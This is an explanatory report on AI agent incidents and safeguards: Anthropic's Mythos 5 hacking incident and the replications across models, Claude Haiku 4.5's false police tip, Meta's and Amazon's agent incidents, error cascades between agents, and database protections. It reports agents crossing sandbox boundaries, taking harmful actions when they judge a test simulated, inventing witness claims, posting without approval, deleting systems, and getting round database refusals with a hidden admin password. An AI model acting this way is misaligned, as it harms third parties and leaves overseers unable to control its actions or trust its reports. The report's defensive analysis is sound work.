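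A clear instruction can become less effective as a run continues. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder to use only the systems named in the task. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. When one turn of its own work followed the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a run might work better, because these restarts began after the model had already gone wrong. But Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and the experiment gives little reason to rely on one sentence at the beginning.

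### How often other models did the same

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models. In the first scenario, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The second scenario used ordinary coding and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment.

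| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication, but its own figures show Sonnet 4.6 doing worse on the ordinary tasks in the second scenario. Those tasks also cast some doubt on Anthropic's view that the behaviour is unlikely in normal use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. They included no such instruction, and most models still tried to cross the boundary in at least a quarter of runs. However, Anthropic deliberately made the tasks impossible to complete within the rules, and it doesn't know how often users set such tasks.

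The rates for the hacking exercise are probably also too high because an automated tester adjusted the scenario to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. That is less worrying than reaching the same conclusion about a real company, but a model that relaxes its standards in simulations is dangerous if it can't reliably tell simulations from real systems.

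### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, in a different kind of test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a form for witnesses.

The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions".

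In this case the model invented the false content itself, whereas in the security tests the models relied on a false premise that the operator had supplied. The operator's mistake here was to leave a gap in the rules. The ban on destructive submissions could have covered a false witness statement, but like the rule against guessing in the PocketOS case, it worked only if the model recognised that it applied.

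The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites local reporting, Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

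Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic judges that they had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents. That seems fair for the tip, which was a single form, whereas Mythos 5 persisted through hundreds of obstacles. But far more companies want agents to fill in forms than to hack. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes another of the October cases, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

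Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, adds that Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the prompts might have prevented some of the failures. But Anthropic expects users to give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it doesn't plan to rely on better prompts alone.

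## Meta and Amazon, 2026: employees who followed an agent's wrong advice

In March 2026, an employee at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed an AI agent's wrong advice, and sensitive data became visible to colleagues who had no right to see it. The agent had only answered a question on an internal forum. Like the false homicide tip, its answer could do harm only if someone believed it, and this employee believed it and had the access needed to act on it.

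A token with fewer permissions might have saved PocketOS's database, but limiting an agent's credentials makes no difference when an employee carries out its advice with their own login. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that sells AI safety software, said the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

### What happened at Meta

The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. After an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, a software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval. It should have shown the answer only to the engineer, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's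 *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the person who followed the advice was the one who had asked the question. Following the advice gave some engineers access to Meta systems that they had no permission to see. Sensitive company and user data stayed open to them for almost two hours according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, or over two hours according to ITPro. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. It said "no user data was mishandled", and a source cited by Engadget knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or that the data had become public.

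None of these accounts explains what the question was, what the agent recommended or what the employee changed. They also don't include how many engineers gained access or how many users' data they could see, so no published figure supports Landymore's "troves" of data or ITPro's "huge amounts". Landymore blames a hallucination, but Meta confirmed only that the advice was inaccurate. The agent could have invented it or taken it from an outdated document. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) is more careful and presents both the advice and the exposure as claims from news reports.

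### Meta's defence of the agent

Posting the answer was an action the agent had no approval to take, although Meta's spokesperson told The Verge, in remarks Slashdot quotes, that the agent had done nothing beyond answering a question. If the agent had shown the draft only to the engineer who requested it, the engineer might have noticed the mistake. That is far from certain, because the engineer may have known no more about the subject than the person asking. The Verge couldn't establish whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway.

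The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. In the spokesperson's view, an engineer who had "known better, or did other checks" would have avoided the incident. This is probably true, but people ask questions on a forum because they don't know the answer. The disclaimer identified the author as a bot but didn't show which parts of the advice were supported by evidence.

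Meta's explanation also seems incomplete. According to Engadget, the company concluded in an internal report that other, unspecified issues had contributed to the breach. Another safeguard may have failed after the employee made the change.

Such advice can look correct even after somebody follows it. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a nightly report can't read a table of customer records. The agent recommends giving read access to a group called `reporting-jobs`, which it says contains only automated programs. The group exists, but it also contains 400 employees. The engineer is allowed to grant access, so the system accepts the command. The report runs that night and the engineer closes the ticket, but the 400 employees can now read the customer records.

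Running the report tests whether the new access is broad enough, but not whether it is too broad. To find the mistake, the engineer would have to list the group's members before granting access, or list everyone who can read the table afterwards. Both lists come from the access system, so the agent's false description of the group can't affect them.

### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. On 2 March it showed incorrect delivery times at checkout, which reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. On 5 March, a six-hour outage kept shoppers from checking out, viewing prices or opening their accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained of problems in early March on Downdetector, a site that tracks outages.

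The first reports used internal documents to link these failures to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times and CNBC found. A document for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that had begun in the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, wrote that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for using generative AI.

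Amazon published a reply around 11 March, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and that none had involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Although Amazon wrote the reply to play down the role of AI, it confirmed that an employee had acted on an AI tool's error.

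Amazon's statement doesn't identify the incident in which an engineer followed an agent's wrong advice. The headline of Roytburg's article connects the advice to the site's six-hour outage, but the statement does not. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon blamed the outage on an "erroneous code deployment", meaning that somebody released faulty code or released code wrongly. The outage could still be the same incident, because an engineer can follow bad advice when releasing code that a person wrote. The statement also gives no basis for attributing the 120,000 lost orders to AI mistakes.

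Amazon's denial and the leaked document conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's count covers outages within about a week, while the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. "GenAI-assisted changes" could also include changes that engineers made by hand after asking an AI tool what to do, which would not count as AI-written code. The deletion doesn't show whether the reference was accurate, since an editor might have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

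The claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. Amazon blames its systems for allowing an engineer's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. This explains why the damage spread, but by Amazon's own account the engineer made the mistake after following an AI tool's advice. Amazon could have kept the incident small with tighter limits, and better advice from the tool could have prevented it.

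### How an outdated page becomes current advice

Agents can avoid inventing many names by looking them up in a company's own records. Replit made its agent search the documentation after the agent made a false claim about recovery. At Amazon, however, the error came from the documentation. A search tool finds the page that best matches the question, and an old page can match as well as a new one.

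Suppose a 2023 wiki page describes server group B as a spare that engineers can restart at any time. In 2025, the company moves live traffic to group B, but nobody updates the page. An engineer asks an AI tool which servers are safe to restart, and it answers, "Group B is the spare, so you can restart it without affecting customers." The tool has read the page correctly but presented its 2023 description as current.

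An engineer who opened the page might notice the date, the name of a colleague who left long ago or a comment warning that the instructions no longer apply. An engineer who reads only the tool's answer won't see those clues unless the answer includes them. A link to the page and the date of its last edit would help, although a recently edited page can still contain an old error. Before restarting anything, the engineer could also check group B's current traffic, since that check doesn't depend on the wiki.

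Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance to help prevent similar problems, but didn't say whether it had corrected or removed the outdated page. If the page is unchanged, the tool could give another engineer the same advice.

### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

In a separate incident at AWS in mid-December 2025, an agent reportedly made the change itself. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which the company also sells to customers, make changes to an AWS system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. This account comes from GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter.

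The outage was smaller than its duration suggests. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on the cloud, in a mainland China region, one of the company's 39. Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program uses, and argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. A person with the same role could indeed have deleted the environment. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment when somebody tells it to, whereas Kiro reportedly chose the deletion to solve a problem. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro made this choice. If the report is right, the agent's choice caused the outage and the role made it possible, much as the agent's guess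 and the powerful token combined at PocketOS.

The employees told the Financial Times that engineers had given the AI tools the same permissions as a human operator and had not required the usual approval from a second person. Amazon replied that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action", according to Futurism. But that request goes to the person running the agent, who may accept the agent's diagnosis of the problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that it also saw the lack of a second reviewer as a weakness.

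The reports don't identify a false statement that led to Kiro's decision. Deleting and recreating an environment is sometimes a sensible repair, and Kiro could have had correct information about the system but failed to account for how long the repair would take. So the incident is better evidence about excessive permissions than about fabricated output.

Later articles are imprecise about some of these details. Engadget's article on Meta dates the outage to 2026, and Landymore attributes at least two AWS outages to Amazon's coding tool. The Financial Times did report a second incident, involving a different AI assistant, but Amazon told GeekWire that it happened in another part of the company.

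### Why people did not catch the errors

Human review failed differently in each case. At Meta, the agent posted its answer before the engineer who requested it could approve it, and the employee who read it evidently didn't check it well enough. In the Kiro incident, the engineers reportedly skipped the second approval. Amazon doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the change based on the outdated wiki. A second engineer might have approved it anyway, especially if neither engineer had any other description of the system.

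The human markers in Gurram's experiment had a similar problem. They agreed closely with one another but had not seen the correct values, and they were wrong in most of the few cases where a program with the correct data disagreed with them. This sample is too small and selective to show what share of errors people miss, but it shows that several careful people can agree on a wrong answer when they all lack the same information.

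People do catch some errors. Yang and colleagues collected claims that users had challenged, but their collection leaves out every false claim that a user believed, so it can't show how often people notice errors. To measure that, researchers would need to plant known errors in advice or code, as Gurram did with tool calls, and count how many reviewers find.

A second reviewer may add less than expected if both reviewers rely on the same source. Suppose an AI tool gives 100 pieces of wrong advice and the first reviewer catches 60. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently would catch 60% of the remaining 40, so 16 would get through. If both reviewers check the advice against the same outdated page, the second may miss all 40.

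The Safety Mag reports that Amazon responded to the retail outages with a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers who change critical shopping systems must get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

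Requiring approval for every change makes sense, because an engineer who types a command by hand after asking an AI tool leaves no AI-written code for a reviewer to notice. But the reviewer will catch an error like the one from the wiki only if they check the current system and not just the engineer's explanation. An automated check can do this without anyone having to judge the advice. In the example with group B, a program that blocks restarts of servers carrying live traffic would have stopped the engineer, even if every colleague had approved.

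## False claims passed from one agent to another

Agents that work in a chain can miss the same error because they often rely on the same description of a system. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) describes a setup in which one agent diagnoses a server failure, another plans the repair, and a third assesses the plan's risks. Each later agent works from the previous agent's output. If the diagnosis is wrong, the risk assessor may see only a plan that makes sense for the diagnosed problem, and so miss the error.

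A single agent may overlook its earlier commands and their results, but they usually stay in its context, at least until the program summarises them. The next agent in a chain may never receive them.

### What a handoff leaves out

Suppose a monitoring agent sees no traffic on a storage volume for an hour and notes that the figures may be out of date. It then tells the next agent, "vol-7 is unused." The message leaves out the time and source of the figures and the warning that they may be out of date.

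Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent undecided between two options can send the same tool call as a confident one. The call's tidy format can also make the decision look better supported than it was. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state along with its decision. In a small test on HotpotQA questions, that state was a better indicator of uncertainty than the answer, a confidence score or a written explanation. However, many companies use models whose internal state they can't access.

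Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what is lost when one agent hands over to another, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or a chain of eight agents played one round each, leaving the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

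For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, not from the length limit. On the games with the largest losses, Liu let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, and notes of the same length then recovered 70% to 82% of the loss.

Only 4% to 6% of the claims in these models' later notes were false, but the next note repeated a false claim 49% to 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% to 20% of the time.

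Agents can also ignore evidence that does reach them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to avoid failure.

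### The Hallucination Snowball experiment

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, an ICML workshop paper, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced the report, and a reviewer checked its internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher saw only the previous agent's text. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

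They describe four states that an error passes through, with Boeing's costs as an example:

| State | Form of the error |
|---|---|
| Raw fact | The researcher gives costs of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion |
| Derived | The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure |
| Narrative | The writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems |
| Invisible | The reviewer approves the analysis as sound |

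GPT-4o, without access to the filings, spotted 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones found 91.9% and 67.1%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the errors became harder to detect, but some had probably dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with another model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers were still in the final report. A planted number that has dropped out can still mislead readers if the report includes a ratio calculated from it.

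That later experiment also tested checks between stages. A program compared each agent's numbers with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. This cut the share of errors in the final report to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% when the program checked only the finished report. Reports without a planted error rose from 28 to 96 out of 140.

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than how it is done. But the experiment doesn't isolate timing, because the final check could only flag errors. A final check that could also correct or hold back a report might have done much better. The program also had the right answers, which companies usually don't have. Even so, in 87 cases it removed a wrong number and the next agent failed to put in the right one. The reports' average quality score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 when there was only a final check.

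### Multiplying the escape rates

Singh and Pawar define the escape rate at each boundary as one minus the share of errors that the check there detects. The rates are 24.6% between researcher and analyst, 48.3% between analyst and writer, and 89.3% between writer and reviewer. Their model multiplies them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

Out of 1,000 errors, 246 would pass the first check, 119 of those would pass the second, and 106 would pass all three. The predicted survival rate is 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and format changes that hid errors from the program.

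A larger problem is the Markov assumption that an error's chance of passing the next check depends only on its current state, not on its history. Multiplying the rates works only if 48.3% is the escape rate among errors that had already passed the first check, but Singh and Pawar calculated every rate from all 346 errors. The first check flagged 261 and missed 85. All three together flagged 266, so the later checks caught only five of those 85. The other 80, or 23.1% of all errors, passed every check, more than twice the share the model predicts. All three checks used the same number-matching program, so they tended to miss the same errors.

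The model also has no state for an error that disappears. Only 56 planted numbers remained in the final reports, so at least 24 of the 80 that passed every check must have dropped out on their own. Such losses also distort the 89.3% figure, because most of the errors were no longer in the text when the third check ran:

| Check after | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Published escape rate | Escape rate among errors still present |
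|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 261 | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst | 243 | 179 | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer | 85 | 37 | 89.3% | 56% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column assumes that every flagged error was still in the text. On this calculation, errors are still harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but catching them is far from impossible. The results also support checking early, because the first check found almost all the errors that the three checks found together.

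### The Hallucination Cascade study

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that later agents usually improved on earlier ones. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects such as DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The models made the errors in these runs themselves, and each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers.

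To score an answer, the researchers split it into individual claims. A program measured how closely each claim matched a list of reference facts, and a language model judged whether the claim was supported. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. It fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in two-agent chains.

They also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what each agent did with them:

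| Result | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Overcorrected (a true claim distorted or removed) | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

"Amplified" means that the new version of a claim scored worse, not that the claim spread further. The third agent corrected more errors than the second and amplified fewer.

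Some of this improvement may come from the order of the models. The published averages fit a design in which GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek second and Llama third, because GPT-5.3's average is exactly that of the first answers and Llama's is exactly that of the third. In a separate comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, against an average of 0.418 in the main runs. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to help, but it seems to account for only part of the fall to 0.272.

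A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents removed or spoiled true claims. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but report no results for them.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A model trained on thousands of texts about photosynthesis can correct another agent's mistake about it from memory, but is unlikely to have memorized one company's costs in a particular year. The agents in Singh and Pawar's chain also no longer had access to the filings, while those in the other study could still see the question and every earlier answer. In experiments on single agents, the agents similarly recovered well on Wikipedia questions but badly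 on simulated patient records.

Both studies found that errors often disappear without a dedicated check. In Singh and Pawar's unchecked reports, 39% of the planted numbers were gone by the end. Both studies also found that the process that removed errors sometimes removed useful information.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found much less correction when they planted a false claim in groups of agents that exchanged messages over several rounds. About 92% of the agents adopted the claim in a layered chain, and about 98% did in a group where every agent could message the others. Using a model, they estimated that an agent that had adopted the claim had at most a 2.5% chance of dropping it in each round.

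In the model, an agent is more likely to accept a false claim when several others repeat it. A single message in the fully connected group had an estimated 37% chance of persuading its reader. The model treats messages as independent, so if three agents repeat the claim, the chance that at least one persuades the reader is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. But all three may be repeating the same source, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

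### Shared memory

When agents work in a chain, each one has a chance to remove an error before passing the work on, but if agents share a memory, a single false entry can reach all of them directly, even weeks later. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that invents a setting for a tool, gets an error message and saves the failed attempt, which other agents then treat as past experience. The invented `react-codeshift` command spread in a similar way, through instruction files that people copied from one project to another.

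Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents with a shared store, then asked another agent questions that it had to answer from the store alone. When the store held one false belief and no true alternative, the agent repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of tests with all four models, including Claude Opus 5. These rates are close to a worst case, because the agent had no other source. When the store also held a true alternative, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, but many others gave both values.

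One check on new entries counted independent sources. It blocked exact copies of a false claim but usually accepted a reworded copy, and it rejected most true claims. Another check accepted only sources labelled authoritative. It kept the rate of false answers at 6% to 9%, but the rate rose to 70% in tests where a reworded false copy carried an official label.

Cleaning up is also harder than in a chain, because many agents may have read a false entry before anyone finds it. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends checking claims before storing them and keeping the evidence with each entry. If an agent stores a false claim, AWS advises rechecking everything that agent wrote in the session and warning the agents that may have read the claim.

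### When the last agent runs a command

These experiments measured what agents wrote or answered, and none of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied changed a shared system. The rates therefore can't predict how often a chain of agents would damage a company's servers. Running a command can make an error easier to find or impossible to undo, depending on the error.

As in a single agent's run, an invented volume name will probably cause an error when an agent uses it, while a false description of a real volume may not. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents that manage infrastructure, lists similar names for production and staging and outdated measurements as likely sources of false descriptions. If an agent deletes vol-7 because an earlier one wrongly called it unused, the cloud provider will report success, and the next agent may take that as confirmation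 that the plan worked.

Restoring an agent's memory may not undo the harm once the agent has changed a system. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for a link. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would let it try again, but its account would still have the wrong name.

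Singh and Pawar's case for early checks also applies to cloud resources, where some facts are easier to check. Their program needed a list of correct values, while a cloud provider can report which server is using vol-7 at that moment. An agent could query the provider before passing on the claim, and the program that runs the deletion could repeat the query just beforehand. But the query can't show whether anyone still needs the data. If vol-7 holds an archive that the company must keep for seven years, it may have no server and no traffic, so the check would allow the deletion.

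## Measures that contain an agent's mistakes

In this hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to "delete the unused test database". The company has two databases with "test" in their names. `orders-test` is unused. `orders-test-2` began as a test copy, but the live shop has stored customers' orders there since a hurried migration in March. Its label is still `environment: test`. The agent finds an old note that describes `orders-test-2` as abandoned and decides to delete that database.

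Existence checks and schema validation would not help, because the name is real and the request is well formed. The company can still put other barriers between the agent's decision and the loss of the orders, but several of them could depend on the same outdated label and would then fail together.

### Looking up the target

An agent may choose the wrong database when a request fits more than one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle such requests. The study tested five combinations of models and agent programs on 69 kinds of routine operations task, such as deleting old branches or restarting services, worded in 2,208 different ways. The agents could run commands without asking for approval. When the prompt named one exact target, agents changed a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. That share rose to 75.1% with the vaguest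 descriptions, such as "the old one".

Signs of danger hardly made the agents more cautious. They acted in 64.0% of runs when the prompt described a shared or production system, and in 65.5% when it described a contained one. Two of the three models were small, so larger ones may guess less.

Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact resource, which is the easiest fix for a user. But engineers often ask an agent to find something because they don't know its name. In those cases, the program that runs the agent can require a lookup before any deletion. For a database, the lookup retrieves its permanent identifier, its account and environment, and the programs currently connected to it from the cloud provider. The deletion has to use the same identifier, so the agent can't check one database and delete another.

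The label on `orders-test-2` would support the agent's mistake, but the list of connections would show that the shop's servers are using the database. The lookup would not flag a database that the company must keep but nobody connects to, such as an archive.

A lookup should query the provider rather than open the database. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair infrastructure, includes a damaged database that an agent can make unrecoverable just by opening it, which can start an automatic clean-up that removes the data needed for the repair.

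### Previewing the change

A preview lists what a command would do without doing it. `terraform plan` and Railway's staged changes are examples. Abdelwahab describes staged changes as a list of differences that the user reviews before anything takes effect.

Previews help engineers notice a change that is larger than expected, such as 14 deletions instead of one. In this case, however, the preview would list one deletion, of a database with "test" in its name, which is what the engineer expects. The preview would help more if it also included facts that the agent had not supplied, such as the number of orders in the database and the time of the most recent order.

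For a preview to help, someone who can recognise the problem also has to read it. In the deleted user accounts case described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the developer recognised the second threatened deletion from an error message, but by then they knew what to look for.

### Rules that reject forbidden changes

A rule engine is a program that checks each proposed change without a human reviewer and rejects any that breaks a rule, such as "no agent may delete a database labelled production". But this rule would allow an agent to delete `orders-test-2` because it isn't labelled production, even if programs still use it. A safer rule would allow an agent to delete a database only if it is labelled "test" and no program has connected to it for 30 days.

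Some filters only search commands for dangerous patterns. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu compared such a filter with a restricted login, which could change data but not the structure of the database. They used scripts to make the same mistakes on several database systems, without any model. On the three systems where they could test both measures, the results were as follows:

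| Mistake | Restricted login stopped | Pattern filter stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table or other object | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Changing the structure in a way that loses data | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Deleting many rows | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Overwriting many rows | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Some of these scores follow from the design. The restricted login stopped every structural change because the researchers had defined it that way, and they wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. The last row is the most relevant to agents that confuse one environment with another. The clean-up is an ordinary command that the login permits, and its wording doesn't show that the agent has mistaken production for staging.

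### Short-lived credentials and separate accounts

The company can also give the agent temporary credentials instead of a permanent key. When the agent needs access, a separate service issues a credential that works only in staging and expires after 15 minutes. The provider then rejects requests to production, even if the agent mistakes production for staging.

Expiry mainly helps by disabling tokens that somebody left in a file months ago. Expiry alone would not have saved PocketOS if the token had still been valid, because the deletion took nine seconds. The effect of limiting a credential to one environment depends on how the provider identifies staging. If the provider goes by the label, the credential covers `orders-test-2`.

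Restricted logins had mixed results when Kaya and colleagues tested them with real agents. They ran small open models on nine database systems, with hidden hazards in many of the tasks. On Valkey, the restricted login cut the number of trials that permanently lost original records from 48 of 432 to none. Nearly all the losses had come from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted login could not run. On PostgreSQL, 21 of 432 trials lost original records with either login. In most of those trials, the agent had deleted or changed individual rows, which a normal application also needs to do.

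Some agents worked around a refusal. In a task about freeing disk space, PostgreSQL refused to empty or delete a table, and the agent deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials. The same happened on MySQL in 8 of 36 trials. The researchers had also hidden an administrator's password in the data, and agents with restricted logins used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. A restricted login therefore protects production only if the agent can't find one with broader access.

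Separate accounts for production and testing make the boundary firmer. A credential from the test account normally has no rights in the production account, so the company doesn't have to label every resource correctly. Separate servers also help, because a command run on a server that holds only staging data can't affect production. In the Valkey trials, production and staging shared one server, and every connection began in the production database. In 23 trials, an agent tried to empty staging without switching databases first and emptied production instead.

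Separate accounts would not protect `orders-test-2` if the live shop used it while it was still in the test account. But someone would have had to give the shop cross-account access first, which would have been a chance to notice the problem.

### Deletion protection

Deletion protection is a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off in a separate request. A company can turn it on for every database, however it is labeled. It would stop the agent's first attempt to delete `orders-test-2`.

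An agent that is sure a database is unused may turn off its deletion protection and try again to delete it. The agent's credential should therefore not include permission to change that setting. Deletion protection also covers only the database as a whole, so an agent could still delete every row in it.

### Soft delete

With soft delete, the provider hides the database or takes it offline but keeps the data for a set period. If the agent deletes `orders-test-2`, the shop stops working within seconds, somebody investigates, and the company restores the orders.

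Soft delete made a large difference in the experiment by Kaya and colleagues. Protected records disappeared in 62 of 432 trials with Cassandra, a database system that by default saves a copy of a table before emptying or deleting it, and the researchers recovered all of them. Records also disappeared in 68 trials with ClickHouse, which by default lets users restore a deleted table for eight minutes. At least 17 of those losses were permanent, because ClickHouse's soft delete doesn't cover deleted rows or emptied tables. The researchers began recovery seconds after each mistake, but a person who noticed a deleted ClickHouse table after ten minutes would have been too late to restore it under the default setting.

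The period therefore has to be longer than the time the company needs to notice a loss, which could be months for data that people use once a quarter. The company also can't count on the agent to report a loss. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent caused damage, Kaya and colleagues found no usable report of it, usually because the agent had run out of steps.

### Backups that the agent's credential cannot reach

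A backup can restore data that no other barrier protected, including individual rows. In the scripted tests on four systems, 68 of the 80 mistakes caused permanent loss when nothing had been prepared, and none did when backups were set up according to the vendors' instructions. But the backups were fresh and no data had been added since, so the tests don't show how much a company would lose. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent deletes `orders-test-2` at 11 p.m., the company could lose 23 hours of orders. Restoring the data also doesn't undo every change. On two of the systems, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration.

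A backup stored next to the original offers little protection from an agent. With default settings, 392 of the agents' trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of these the agents lost only a backup copy stored in the same database. In most of those 215, the agent's task was to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the original data could also delete the backups.

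A safer design copies the data to a separate account, using a credential that can add backups but not delete them. The agent then can't delete the copies, even if it has full control of the shop's account. This design doesn't help if the agent entered wrong values weeks ago and every remaining backup contains them.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

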